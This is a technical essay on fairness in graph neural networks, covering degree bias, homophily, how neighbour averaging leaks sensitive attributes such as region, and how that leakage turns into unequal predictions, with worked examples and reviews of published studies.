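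Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, surveyed 38 papers on degree bias and found 11 different explanations for it. The most common, given in 21 papers, was that the neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes contain too little information or too much noise. Another, given in seven papers, was that high-degree nodes dominate training.

Some of the explanations conflict. Three papers state that the representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly around the centre of their class, while another states that these representations vary more. Only three of the 38 papers offered a theory that explicitly linked a node's degree to its error, so Subramonian and colleagues derived one.

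### A bound on the error

Take a node and one wrong class, and let s be the model's score for the wrong class minus its score for the true class. The model prefers the wrong class when s is positive. Subramonian and colleagues treat the graph and labels as fixed and the features as random draws that depend on each node's class, so s is random too. If s is negative on average, then

P(model prefers the wrong class) ≤ 1 / (1 + R), with R = (mean of s)² / (variance of s)

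R is large when the node lies far from the boundary between the two classes relative to the random spread of its score. The bound is 50 percent at R = 1, 20 percent at R = 4 and 10 percent at R = 9. It is loose because it holds for every distribution of s. If s follows a normal distribution, the true probability at R = 4 is only 2.3 percent.

To see how R depends on the graph, they analyse a linear model that averages features over walks of zero, one and up to L steps, with separate weights for each length. For this model,

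R ≥ (Σ_l β_l)² / (M (L + 1) Σ_l α_l), with l = 0, 1, …, L

Here M is an upper limit on the variance that any single node's features contribute to the score. The other two quantities describe the node's surroundings:

- β_l, the prediction homogeneity, is the average score difference that the model assigns to the nodes at the end of l-step random walks. It is strongly negative when the model places most of those nodes in the original node's own class, as it tends to do when they share its label or were in the training set.
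- α_l, the collision probability, is the chance that two separate random walks of l steps from the node end at the same place. It is low when the neighbourhood is diverse.

Diversity matters because averaging cancels independent errors. A walk of zero steps always ends where it began, so α_0 = 1. A one-step walk reaches each of d neighbours with equal probability, so α_1 = 1/d. With one layer, the collision probabilities therefore contribute the factor

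1 / (1/d + 1)

which is 0.50 for a node with one neighbour, 0.80 for four and 0.95 for 20. Suppose the rest of the formula equals 4 for every node. The guaranteed R is then 2.0 at degree 1 and 3.8 at degree 20, and the ceiling on the error falls from 33 to 21 percent. Most of the improvement comes from the first few neighbours, which fits the shape of the error curves that Tang and colleagues plotted.

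The 1 in the denominator comes from the node's own features, which this model keeps in a separate term, as GraphSAGE does. This term narrows the disparity between the two nodes. If the model used only the average over neighbours, the factor would equal d and differ twentyfold between them.

With more layers, having more neighbours can add little diversity. In the six-node graph, node 1 has two neighbours and node 3 has three. Their one-step collision probabilities are 0.50 and 0.33, but their two-step probabilities are 0.29 and 0.28, because many walks from node 3 return to it. Subramonian and colleagues regard the collision probability as more fundamental than degree. They found that its inverse generally rises with degree in real networks, but they have no exact formula relating it to degree beyond one step.

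### Symmetric normalisation and plain averaging

A GCN's symmetric normalisation gives the representations of low-degree nodes a different distribution from the one a plain average would give, but it has little effect on R. Suppose there are no self-loops and every neighbour has degree 4 and a feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

| Weighting | Node's degree | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
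|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Plain average | 20 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Symmetric | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Symmetric | 20 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 4.5 |

Under plain averaging, the representations of low- and high-degree nodes centre on the same point, but those of low-degree nodes spread more widely and so cross the class boundary more often. Under symmetric normalisation, the representations of low-degree nodes lie closer to the boundary without spreading more widely. The ratio in the last column is the same under both, and its square is R. This resolves the conflict between the two explanations. High-degree representations can vary more in a GCN, but this does not make them harder to classify, because their distance from the boundary grows as well.

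Symmetric normalisation also affects training speed. Subramonian and colleagues prove that, all else being equal, one training step can change a node's loss by at most an amount proportional to √d, where d is the node's number of neighbours. This limit is about 4.5 times higher for a node with 20 neighbours than for a node with one. The corresponding limit for plain averaging does not contain √d. Slow learning matters mainly when training stops early, since all their models eventually fitted the training nodes about as well as any network of this type could.

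### Evidence from eight datasets

Subramonian and colleagues tested the theory on two citation networks, two co-authorship networks, two Amazon product networks, and the Wikipedia networks Chameleon and Squirrel. They trained three-layer models with symmetric normalisation, plain averaging or attention, ten times each. These models used ReLU, unlike the linear model in the theory.

On the first six datasets, where linked nodes tend to share labels, high-degree nodes generally had a lower test loss under all three weightings. The representations of low-degree nodes usually varied more than those of high-degree nodes under plain averaging, and less or about as much under symmetric normalisation. Under symmetric normalisation, the training loss fell more slowly for low-degree nodes than for high-degree nodes. On Citeseer, the training-loss curves for the two groups overlapped for about the first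 20 passes with plain averaging, but separated with symmetric normalisation.

Subramonian and colleagues trained on all but 1,500 nodes, which left about 65 percent of their version of Citeseer for training. Even when a paper has only one neighbour, that neighbour is labelled about two times in three. Degree bias persisted, so a lack of nearby labels is unlikely to be its only cause.

Their plots show loss, which can exaggerate how many more mistakes the model makes on low-degree nodes. In the example above, suppose the mean is the true class's score minus the score of one rival class. The model is right at both degrees, but the loss is 0.47 at degree 1 and 0.10 at degree 20 because the model is less confident about the degree-1 node. Tang and colleagues measured error rates, which do not have this problem.

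Chameleon and Squirrel showed no degree bias. Subramonian and colleagues explain that extra neighbours do not help when they mostly belong to other classes. The versions of the datasets they used contain many duplicate nodes, which Platonov and colleagues later removed, so the result is weak evidence on its own. The reversed gap on Amazon-Ratings, another network with low homophily, also supports the explanation.

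But degree bias can persist even when homophily is low. If a node's neighbours reliably belong to one particular other class, each additional neighbour makes the pattern clearer. The linear model can learn such a pattern because it has separate weights for each distance. Subramonian and colleagues dismiss this possibility because averaging makes linked nodes alike, but their objection applies to a plain GCN, not to a model with separate weights.

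### What the theory assumes

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, high-degree test nodes tend to have a lower probability of misclassification however the network is trained. The theorems prove the weaker claim that a diverse neighbourhood, or one that the model places in the right class, lowers an upper bound on the error. A low bound guarantees a low error, but a node with a high bound may still have a low error.

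The derivation also leaves out the non-linear function between layers and treats the weights as fixed, although training fits them to some of the same features. Most importantly, it assumes that the features of different nodes are independent once their classes are known. Neighbours often resemble each other in ways that their classes don't explain, for example when papers by the same group use the same words. Extra neighbours then help less than the theory implies. If the errors of any two neighbours have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 20 neighbours cuts the variance to 0.24 of its original value instead of 0.05.

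### Remedies

Tang and colleagues combined two remedies. They gave nodes of different degrees partly different weights, and they added pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions for unlabelled nodes. Uncertain pseudo-labels counted less in training. The table shows accuracy on Cora in percent.

| Method | 0.5% of papers labelled | 4% labelled |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 35.9 | 75.7 |
| Degree-specific weights only | 36.1 | 77.0 |
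| Pseudo-labels only | 52.1 | 80.2 |
| Both | 53.6 | 81.1 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the pseudo-labels, and it shrinks as true labels become more common. The combined method helped most for nodes with one to five neighbours. This supports the explanation that nodes with few neighbours are classified worse because they have few labelled neighbours, at least when labels are scarce.

*RawlsGCN* (2022) changes the normalisation instead, so that each row and each column of the propagation matrix adds up to 1. In a GCN, a node with 20 neighbours of degree 4 feeds into the next layer with a total weight of 2.0, while a node with only one such neighbour has a total weight of 0.8. The new matrix gives both a total of 1. Accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the accuracy with three other normalisations, and degree bias was much smaller. According to the survey *Graph Learning* (2025), the method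 adds no parameters and leaves the architecture unchanged.

Other methods edit the edges. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) proposes learning which edges to change instead of choosing them at random. If a method deletes each edge with probability 0.2, a node with one neighbour loses it a fifth of the time, while a node with 20 neighbours almost never loses them all. Randomly added edges make the representations of unrelated nodes more similar. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) changes the training loss rather than the edges. It uses labels to decide which nodes should have similar representations, and weights each pair by how hard it is to learn.

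*Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (2026) tests a remedy for nodes whose neighbourhoods have unusual homophily, whatever the nodes' degree. Retraining only the last layer of a GCN raised macro-F1 on nodes with unusually low homophily by 0.025 on Pubmed and 0.036 on ogbn-arxiv. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts every class equally. The same retraining gave GraphSAGE larger gains of 0.116 and 0.053. The representations therefore already contained some of the information needed to classify these nodes.

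A method can narrow the accuracy gap between high-degree and low-degree nodes mainly by doing worse on the high-degree ones. On Elec-Computers, Guo and colleagues found a gap of 20.3 points for the GCN and 12.4 for LLaGA, which connects a graph to a large language model. LLaGA was 5.6 points less accurate than the GCN on high-degree products and only 2.3 points more accurate on low-degree ones, a gain smaller than the variation between its runs. None of the 12 methods they tested had the smallest gap on every dataset.

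### From degree to social groups

Degree bias can be unfair in itself, for example to junior researchers with few co-authors. It causes a disparity between groups such as women and men only if their links differ in number or kind.

Suppose a model misclassifies 30 percent of people with few links and 15 percent of everyone else, in each of two groups. If 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second have few links, their error rates are 24 and 19.5 percent. If both groups have the same share of people with few links, their error rates are equal, however strong the degree bias is.

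Groups with equal degrees can still differ in who their members are linked to. Averaging helps less when a person's neighbours are split more evenly between the classes, so a group with more mixed neighbourhoods would have more errors. So would a group whose members have fewer labelled neighbours.

Guo and colleagues report that the GCN's ROC AUC on Tolokers differs by 10.2 points between workers with different levels of education. They do not report degrees for these groups, so degree bias may or may not be the cause. A difference in accuracy does not always appear in ΔSP or ΔEO, which compare rates of positive predictions.

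The direction of degree bias also depends on the task. *Networked Inequality* (2023), which studies how GCNs predict missing links, cites earlier work in which low-degree nodes often got better predictions than high-degree ones. It also argues that treating people of similar degree alike does not stop well-connected people from gaining more links. For node classification, Subramonian and colleagues caution that reducing degree bias may not give protected groups equal opportunity. It can even cause harm, since a surveillance system that classifies poorly connected people more accurately intrudes further on their privacy.

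## How neighbours reveal a sensitive attribute

Removing a sensitive attribute such as region or gender from a GCN's inputs does not prevent leakage, meaning the attribute can still be predicted from the node representations. Other features are usually weakly correlated with the attribute. Because people tend to link to members of their own group, averaging over neighbours can strengthen this correlation until the attribute is easy to predict.

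### Why links follow social categories

Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to have more contact than dissimilar people homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews decades of research and finds homophily in marriage, friendship, advice at work and who appears together in public. In the United States, race and ethnicity divided personal networks most sharply, followed roughly by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. In one national survey, only 8 percent of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would produce.

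Part of this pattern is what chance alone would produce given the sizes of the groups, which McPherson and colleagues call baseline homophily. They call the excess over that level inbreeding homophily. Researchers found that American third-graders had about two thirds as many cross-race friendships as expected by chance, and that middle-schoolers had only a tenth as many.

The excess can arise without any preference for similar people, because people meet in neighbourhoods, schools, workplaces and clubs, most of which are less mixed than the population. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, distinguish choice homophily, which comes from preferring similar people, from induced homophily, which comes from having mostly similar people to choose from. If most teachers are women and most investment bankers are men, friendships at work will mostly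 join people of the same gender even if nobody prefers friends of their own gender.

Kossinets and Watts followed 30,396 e-mail users at a large American university over one academic year. Similar pairs were more likely than average to start writing to each other. But most new contacts arose between people who already shared an acquaintance, a class or some other group, and earlier choices had partly shaped these circles. A modest preference for similar people can therefore grow into strong segregation over many rounds of such choices.

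A GCN's propagation matrix is the same whatever the reason for a link, but the reason matters for the features. The sorting that brings people together also affects features such as their school, income or hobbies. In the United States, for example, ethnic groups differ in education and occupation as well as in whom they know. A feature that carries some information about the sensitive attribute without being the attribute itself is called a proxy.

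Jiang and colleagues measured sensitive homophily of 95.3 percent in the Pokec-n social network, 95.1 percent in Pokec-z and 72.4 percent in the network of NBA players. The Pokec figures are probably high largely because people mostly befriend those who live nearby.

*FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average user in Pokec-z has 19.2 neighbours, of whom 0.9 live in the other region. About 63 percent of users have no neighbours there, and the remaining 37 percent have about 2.4 on average. In Pokec-n, 69 percent have no neighbours in the other region. Neighbours are more mixed in Bail, a criminal-justice network with race as the sensitive attribute, where the average person has 34.0 neighbours and 15.8 of them belong to the other group.

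### A weak proxy on six nodes

The six-node graph of two triangles joined by the edge 3–4 is small enough to work through leakage in full. Let nodes 1, 2 and 3 form group A and nodes 4, 5 and 6 form group B. Suppose we delete the group from the data and keep one feature. Guessing A when this feature is positive and B when it is negative is right for four of the six nodes. Multiplying the feature by Â, without weights or a non-linear function, gives the following values.

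| Node | Group | Feature | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 2 | A | −1 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | B | −1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 5 | B | 1 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| 6 | B | −1 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

After one step, nodes 2 and 5 have the correct sign because their neighbours' values outweigh their own. Nodes 3 and 4 are at zero because the contributions from the two triangles cancel. After two steps, all six nodes have the correct sign. An MLP uses only a node's own feature and could classify at most four of the six correctly.

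Averaging separates the groups here because the feature is positive on average in one triangle and negative on average in the other. If the values were 1, −1, 1 in both triangles, two steps would give 0.34, 0.34 and 0.42 in each, and the groups would be indistinguishable.

The example shows only that the arithmetic works. Six coin tosses would match the groups at least four times in about one case out of three, so the proxy's match with the groups could be due to chance. The group could still be recovered on this graph, because the members of a triangle share the same chance result. But a rule learned from this graph would carry over to another only if the proxy really differs between the groups.

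### The same effect in larger groups

The two-class model used earlier for accuracy gives the size of the effect in a larger network. Replace the two classes with two regions of equal size, so that h becomes the sensitive homophily. Each person has a proxy whose average is slightly positive in one region and slightly negative in the other. As before, averaging over a node and its d neighbours multiplies the squared ratio of signal to noise by

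(1 + d(2h − 1))² / (d + 1)

Suppose the proxy's sign matches the region for 60 percent of people, and everyone has 20 neighbours.

| Neighbours from own region | h | Factor | Region guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 17.2 | 85% |
| 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 5.8 | 73% |
| 12 of 20 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 61% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 2 of 20 | 0.1 | 10.7 | 80% |

The top row resembles Pokec-z. Real profiles contain many features, and weak proxies reveal more in combination. Ten independent proxies of the same strength would reveal the region of 79 percent of people from their own features, and averaging over 20 neighbours would raise this to more than 99.9 percent.

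As with classes, the traces cancel when neighbours come equally from both groups, which is nearly the case for gender in Pokec-n. A network in which people mostly link to the other group also reveals the attribute, because a classifier can learn to reverse the sign of the traces.

### The theorem of Jiang and colleagues

Jiang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem about one round of averaging. They consider random graphs with n nodes, of which a share c belongs to group B and the rest to group A. Each edge appears independently of the others, with probability p between two members of the same group and q between members of different groups:

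p = ρh / (c² + (1 − c)²)

q = ρ(1 − h) / (2c(1 − c))

Here ρ is the fraction of possible edges that exist and h is the sensitive homophily. Each denominator is the share of node pairs of that kind. The features are normally distributed with mean μ_A in group A and μ_B in group B, and the same covariance matrix Σ in both.

They measure bias by the mutual information between features and group, which is the amount by which knowing a node's features reduces uncertainty about its group. No simple formula exists for it in this model, so they use an upper bound:

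bound = −(1 − c) ln[(1 − c) + c e^(−D_AB)] − c ln[c + (1 − c) e^(−D_BA)]

D_AB and D_BA are the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two groups' feature distributions, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, taken in each direction. With groups of equal size and equal divergences D, the bound simplifies to −ln(½ + ½e^(−D)). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and approaches ln 2, about 0.69, when a node's features give its group away completely. Before averaging, both divergences equal

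D = ½ (μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_B)

Averaging changes both the means and the spread. Let n_A and n_B be the sizes of the groups, and let

ζ₁ = (n_A − 1)p + 1 + n_B q

ζ₂ = (n_B − 1)p + 1 + n_A q

ν₁ = ((n_A − 1)p + 1) / ζ₁

ν₂ = n_A q / ζ₂

ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the expected numbers of nodes in the average of a group A node and of a group B node, counting the node itself. ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of group A in those two averages. (These formulas follow the derivation in the paper's appendix, because the versions in its main text contain misprints.) After averaging, the group means differ by (ν₁ − ν₂)(μ_A − μ_B), and the covariances are Σ/ζ₁ and Σ/ζ₂. The theorem states that the bound on mutual information rises whenever

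(ν₁ − ν₂)² min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1

For two large groups of equal size and nodes with d neighbours on average, ν₁ − ν₂ is (1 + d(2h − 1))/(d + 1) and both ζ₁ and ζ₂ are d + 1. The theorem's left-hand side then equals the factor in the previous table. The theorem is therefore the two-class condition for accuracy, with social groups in place of classes. The averaging that helps a GCN predict a paper's subject from noisy words also helps it predict a person's region from noisy profiles.

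A tendency to link within a group does not always increase bias, contrary to a common belief. In the balanced case, it does so only when sensitive homophily exceeds 0.67 if people have three neighbours on average, 0.62 if they have ten and 0.55 if they have a hundred. Below these thresholds, averaging blurs the difference between groups, unless homophily is so low that cross-group links reveal a person's group.

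The result depends strongly on group sizes. In the model, with the NBA network's homophily and group sizes, US players make up 82 percent of a US player's neighbours and 62 percent of an overseas player's. The two averages are therefore similar, and ν₁ − ν₂ is only about 0.2 when players have many neighbours. The condition holds only if overseas players have at least about 16 neighbours on average. With the homophily and group sizes of Pokec-z, it holds for any number of neighbours.

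Jiang and colleagues checked the theorem's predictions on artificial graphs of 10,000 nodes, with about ten neighbours each at the standard setting. They measured how much the gap in positive predictions grew during averaging. Higher homophily generally made the gap grow more, and so did more edges, more nodes and more evenly sized groups. The tests held the density ρ fixed, so doubling the number of nodes also doubled each node's number of neighbours. People on a social platform do not gain friends in proportion to its membership, so the number of neighbours is a better guide to the gap's growth than the size of the network.

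### What the theorem leaves open

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so bias can also rise when the condition does not hold. It also concerns an upper bound on the mutual information, and that bound can rise when the mutual information does not. This second limitation disappears when the groups are equal in size, because the two covariances are then the same and mutual information always grows with the separation between the groups.

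The proof assumes that features are normally distributed, but real profile features are mostly words and categories. It also assumes that edges are independent, but in real networks friends of friends tend to become friends. Finally, it assumes that a node's features are unrelated to its links once its group is known. As in the theory of degree bias, neighbours who resemble each other in ways other than group membership break this assumption, so leakage should grow more slowly with degree than the model implies.

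The derivation also fixes the number of same-group neighbours at its expected value, as Ma and colleagues did in their condition for accuracy, and so omits the variance from the random mix of neighbours. It uses a plain average too, while a GCN's weights depend on degree. This dependence means a GCN can leak an attribute even when no feature is a proxy for it. For example, if people in one region typically have more links, their representations will tend to have larger values, even if profiles in the two regions are alike.

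Finally, the theorem contains no trained weights. Training for a different task could discard the proxies or emphasise them, so evidence from trained networks is needed.

### Predicting region from a trained network

Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, tested whether networks trained on Pokec-z encode users' region. They trained a two-layer MLP and a two-layer GCN to predict users' working field from features that did not include region. The networks had the same layer sizes and non-linear function, so only the averaging differed. When each network had reached its best performance, they froze its first layer and used the output to represent each user. They then trained a probe, in this case a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), to predict region from these representations.

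With the MLP's representations, the probe assigned every user to the larger region, even users in the smaller region whose neighbours all lived there too. With the GCN's representations, the probe was much more accurate for users whose neighbours mostly lived in the smaller region. Lin and colleagues conclude that averaging gathers information about a user's region from their neighbours.

The result fits the arithmetic well. The MLP and the GCN received the same features, and any trace of region in them was too faint for a linear probe to detect until the GCN had averaged it. A probe's overall accuracy can mislead because the larger region contains roughly 64 percent of the users in Pokec-z, so a probe that learned nothing about region could be right that often by always predicting the larger one. Accuracy is not very informative until it is split by group, or by neighbourhood as in this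 experiment.

A linear probe sets a lower limit on what a representation contains. A more flexible classifier might have found region in the MLP's representations as well, so the experiment does not show that they were free of it. A successful probe shows that information about region was available to the next layer, but does not prove that the network used it to predict working field.

### Why shrinking distances are not enough

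Lin and colleagues also offer a theory of why averaging increases bias. They assume that each representation is the sum of a fair part and a bias residual, the part that leads to unequal predictions. They define the bias of a layer as

bias = 1 / (expected squared distance of a node's residual from the centre of its group)

The idea is that when every member of a group lies near the group's centre, a node's position gives its group away. For a linear GCN that takes a plain average over neighbours, they prove that

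distance after a layer = E[1/d] × distance before it

where both distances are expected squared distances and E[1/d] is the average of one over the degree. If every node averages over ten others, the squared distance falls to a tenth and the bias is ten times as high. (The paper prints the resulting inequality between the two biases the wrong way round.)

The proof assumes a random graph in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. Apart from the effect of group size, people in such a graph are as likely to link across groups as within them, so it lacks the sensitive homophily that reveals the sensitive attribute in Pokec. The proof also assumes that all nodes' features come from one distribution, so the features do not differ systematically between groups.

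Without homophily, shrinking distances can mean less leakage. Suppose the residuals in two equally large groups centre on 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can then identify a node's group 84 percent of the time. If each node averages itself with ten neighbours, each equally likely to come from either group, the centres move to 0.09 and −0.09, while the standard deviation falls only to about 0.42. The classifier is then right only about 59 percent of the time. Yet the bias as Lin and colleagues define it rises from 1 to 5.8, because their definition does not include the distance between the two centres.

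The same paper also gives a more accurate condition for when neighbours reveal nothing. If the group proportions are the same in every node's neighbourhood, counting the node itself, then the residuals of all nodes centre on the same point, whatever their group. This extends the h = 0.5 case from the table to groups of any size. Lin and colleagues use this result to design a neighbour-sampling method that reduces bias.

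### Leakage as lost uncertainty

Yang and colleagues measure leakage by the conditional entropy of the sensitive attribute given a node's representation:

H(s | x) = −E[log P(s | x)]

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the group that remains after seeing x, so a lower value means more leakage. For the six nodes, the uncertainty is 1 bit before seeing the feature and 0.92 bits after, because guessing the group from either value is right two times out of three. After two rounds of averaging, it falls to zero. Mutual information equals the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty, so when conditional entropy falls, the mutual information that Jiang and colleagues bound rises by the same amount.

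To analyse averaging, Yang and colleagues use a linear function that scores how well a representation fits each group. They assume that the score for a node's true group is higher on average than the score for the other group, by some margin g. A node's new representation is its own feature vector plus the average over its neighbours. If a share h of the neighbours belongs to its own group, they add hg to the margin, and the others subtract (1 − h)g. The new margin is

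g + hg − (1 − h)g = 2hg

which is larger than g whenever h is above one half. At a homophily of 0.95, the margin almost doubles.

A larger margin does not by itself mean more leakage. Adding two vectors makes all the numbers larger, including the noise, and multiplying every representation by two would also double the margin without revealing anything. Leakage depends on the margin relative to the noise. If the noise in different nodes is independent, the squared ratio changes by the factor

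4h² / (1 + 1/d)

With 20 neighbours, this exceeds 1 for any h above about 0.51, so the conclusion nearly survives.

It survives partly because this update gives a node's own features the same weight as all its neighbours together, whereas a GCN gives the node's own features a weight of only about 1/(d + 1). At h = 0.55 and 20 neighbours, the update of Yang and colleagues raises the squared ratio by 15 percent, while a GCN's average reduces it to 43 percent of its original value. Models that preserve more of a node's own features, as GraphSAGE does, may therefore leak the sensitive attribute at levels of homophily where a GCN would not.

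Yang and colleagues tested the prediction by training a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from raw features and again from features after this update. They compared the average probability that the classifier gave to the true group instead of entropy, whose logarithm was numerically unstable. The probability was higher after the update, even for features that they had first altered to hide the attribute. The altered features leaked much less overall, but altering them did not stop neighbours from adding information back.

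### Harmless features that become proxies

A common method of removing proxies by hand is to compute each feature's correlation with the sensitive attribute and delete the features that correlate most strongly. But a GCN works with averaged features, whose correlations can be quite different.

On the six nodes, the correlation between feature and group rises from 0.33 before averaging to more than 0.99 after two steps. In the larger model, with 20 neighbours and a homophily of 0.95, a proxy that matches the region 60 percent of the time has a correlation with region of 0.25 before averaging and 0.72 afterwards. Someone who removed only features with a correlation above 0.3 before averaging would keep this proxy.

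Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, observed such changes in real data, using German and Credit, two networks of bank customers. On German, several features' correlations with the sensitive attribute shifted markedly after averaging, and one feature went from almost unrelated to strongly correlated. On Credit, the correlations hardly moved. Whether a feature reveals the sensitive attribute after averaging therefore depends on the graph as well as on the feature.

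They then deleted four features, chosen once by the correlations in the original data and once by the correlations after averaging. The table shows ΔSP on German, in percentage points. GIN is a graph network that adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them.

| Model | All features | Deleted by original correlation | Deleted by correlation after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 29.26 | 8.25 | 6.58 |
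| GCN | 35.17 | 11.39 | 8.29 |
| GIN | 13.56 | 3.01 | 1.46 |

Either way of choosing features removes most of the gap, and choosing them by their correlations after averaging works better for all three models. Predictive performance fell only slightly. For the GCN, ROC AUC went from 74.1 with all features to 73.8 with the first method and 72.8 with the second. ΔEO also improved for the MLP and the GCN, but for GIN it was higher with the second method than with the first, at 2.67 points against 1.72.

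Wang and colleagues interpret the larger reduction from the second choice as evidence that models should account for averaging. But the MLP's gap also fell further when the averaged correlations guided the deletion, even though an MLP does no averaging and changes in correlation during propagation cannot affect it. Averaging over neighbours may simply have given a less noisy estimate of which features are related to the attribute. The extra reduction was larger for the GCN, 3.1 points against 1.7, but the comparison covers one dataset and four deleted features.

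On Credit, the MLP and the GCN each had the same results under both choices, which suggests that the two choices contained the same four features. The GCN's ΔSP fell only from 12.86 to 12.00. Deleting the most suspicious features can therefore leave most of a gap, either because many weaker proxies remain or because the gap reflects a difference in the true labels.

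## How leaked information becomes unequal predictions

A GCN's representations can reveal a person's region without its predictions depending on region. Leakage leads to a prediction gap only if the final classifier uses the leaked information, which training encourages when region and label are correlated. A gap can also arise, even in the same graph, because one group's neighbourhoods carry less information about the label, so the model makes more mistakes on that group.

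### When the classifier uses the group signal

The last step of a GCN multiplies each node's representation by learned weights w to get a score. If μ_0 and μ_1 are the average representations of two groups, their average scores differ by

w · (μ_0 − μ_1)

This is zero when w is perpendicular to the difference between the two averages, however large that difference is. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) use the same reasoning for models that predict a number instead of a class, and prove that the groups' average predictions differ by at most the length of w times the distance between μ_0 and μ_1.

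An invented example shows when training gives weight to the group. Half of the people live in the north and half in the south, and half of all people have label 1. Each representation has a label coordinate, which centres on m for label 1 and −m for label 0, and a group coordinate, which centres on 1 in the north and −1 in the south. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The group coordinate alone identifies the region 84 percent of the time, so leakage is strong. The classifier adds b times the group coordinate to the label coordinate and predicts label 1 if the result is positive. If northerners have label 1 more often by a label gap g, written as a fraction, a least-squares fit gives

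b = g / (m(2 − g²))

| m | Label gap | Fitted b | ΔSP if b were 0 | ΔSP with fitted b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.06 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.22 | 27.3 | 36.9 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 1.09 | 6.3 | 56.7 |

With no label gap, region does not help predict the label, so the fit ignores it and ΔSP is zero despite the leakage. With a label gap and a clear label coordinate, the classifier uses region a little, and ΔSP stays just below the label gap. When the label coordinate is weak, as in the last row, the classifier relies mostly on region, and ΔSP exceeds the label gap by 17 points. Training leads to this because relying on region raises accuracy from 57.9 to 64.8 percent. The gain is uneven, since the classifier correctly labels 81 percent of the people whose label is the common one in their region but only 27 percent of the rest.

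Averaging over neighbours changes b by changing the noise. Less noise in the group coordinate raises b, and less noise in the label coordinate lowers it. A GCN should therefore rely on the group more than an MLP does when averaging sharpens the group signal more than the label signal. This is likely when sensitive homophily is much higher than label homophily, as in the Pokec and NBA networks.

A model can learn to use group membership because of a chance imbalance among its training nodes, even if group and label are uncorrelated in the whole population. In a random sample of 500 labelled people from two equally large groups, the gap between the groups' label rates has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

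Experiments with artificial graphs fit this account. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated seven graphs whose label gap rises from 0 to 72 points in steps of 12, and trained a two-layer GCN on each. For the training nodes that the GCN misclassified, they compared the two groups' average gradients, which show how the errors would change the model. The difference grew with the imbalance between group and label (correlation 0.90) and with the GCN's ΔSP (0.93). The groups' errors therefore differ more in kind as group membership better predicts the label. But a perfect classifier's ΔSP would also rise from 0 to 72 on these graphs, so the result does not show that the GCN amplifies the gap.

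If the correlation between group and label is removed from the training data, the model should gain nothing by using the group. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, divided the labelled nodes into four cells by label and group, then repeated nodes from the small cells or gave them more weight. These simple changes matched or beat purpose-built fair models on the German, Bail and Credit datasets. The result only partly supports this account, because the same changes also give more weight in training to small subgroups that the model would otherwise learn poorly.

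### When one group's neighbourhoods are less informative

A model can treat groups unequally even if it gives no weight to group membership. Let q be the share of a group with label 1, t the model's accuracy on those members, and n its accuracy on members with label 0. The group's rate of positive predictions is

q t + (1 − q)(1 − n)

Suppose the model correctly classifies 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B, with the same accuracy for both labels within each group, because group B's neighbourhoods are more mixed. ΔEO is then 20 points. If half of each group has label 1, ΔSP is zero, because missed positives and false positives cancel out within each group. If only 20 percent of each group has label 1, the model predicts label 1 for 26 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B, so ΔSP is 12 points. A study that reports only ΔSP can therefore miss a large difference in accuracy.

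Noisier scores also matter when the groups' average scores are equal. Suppose scores centre on −1 in both groups and a score above zero gives a positive prediction. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 2 percent of a group get a positive prediction, and with a standard deviation of 2, 31 percent do. For classification, Kariotakis and Konar's bound therefore includes the spread within each group:

gap in average probability ≤ (‖W‖ δ + 2 max_k √tr(W C_k Wᵀ)) / (2√2)

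W is the classifier's weight matrix, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. δ is the largest distance between two groups' average representations, and C_k is the covariance matrix of the representations in group k. The bound applies to average predicted probabilities, while ΔSP counts hard predictions. The bound also stays above zero when two groups have identical distributions but scores vary within them, so a large value does not prove a gap exists.

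Members of a group may have fewer links, fewer labelled neighbours or more mixed neighbourhoods, and they may also sit further from the centre of the network. *Marginal Nodes Matter* (2023) reports that graph networks do worse on peripheral nodes in several graphs, and attributes this to those nodes' distance from other nodes. It studies position instead of sensitive attributes, but a group that is at the periphery more often would be affected more.

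### Ten types of edge

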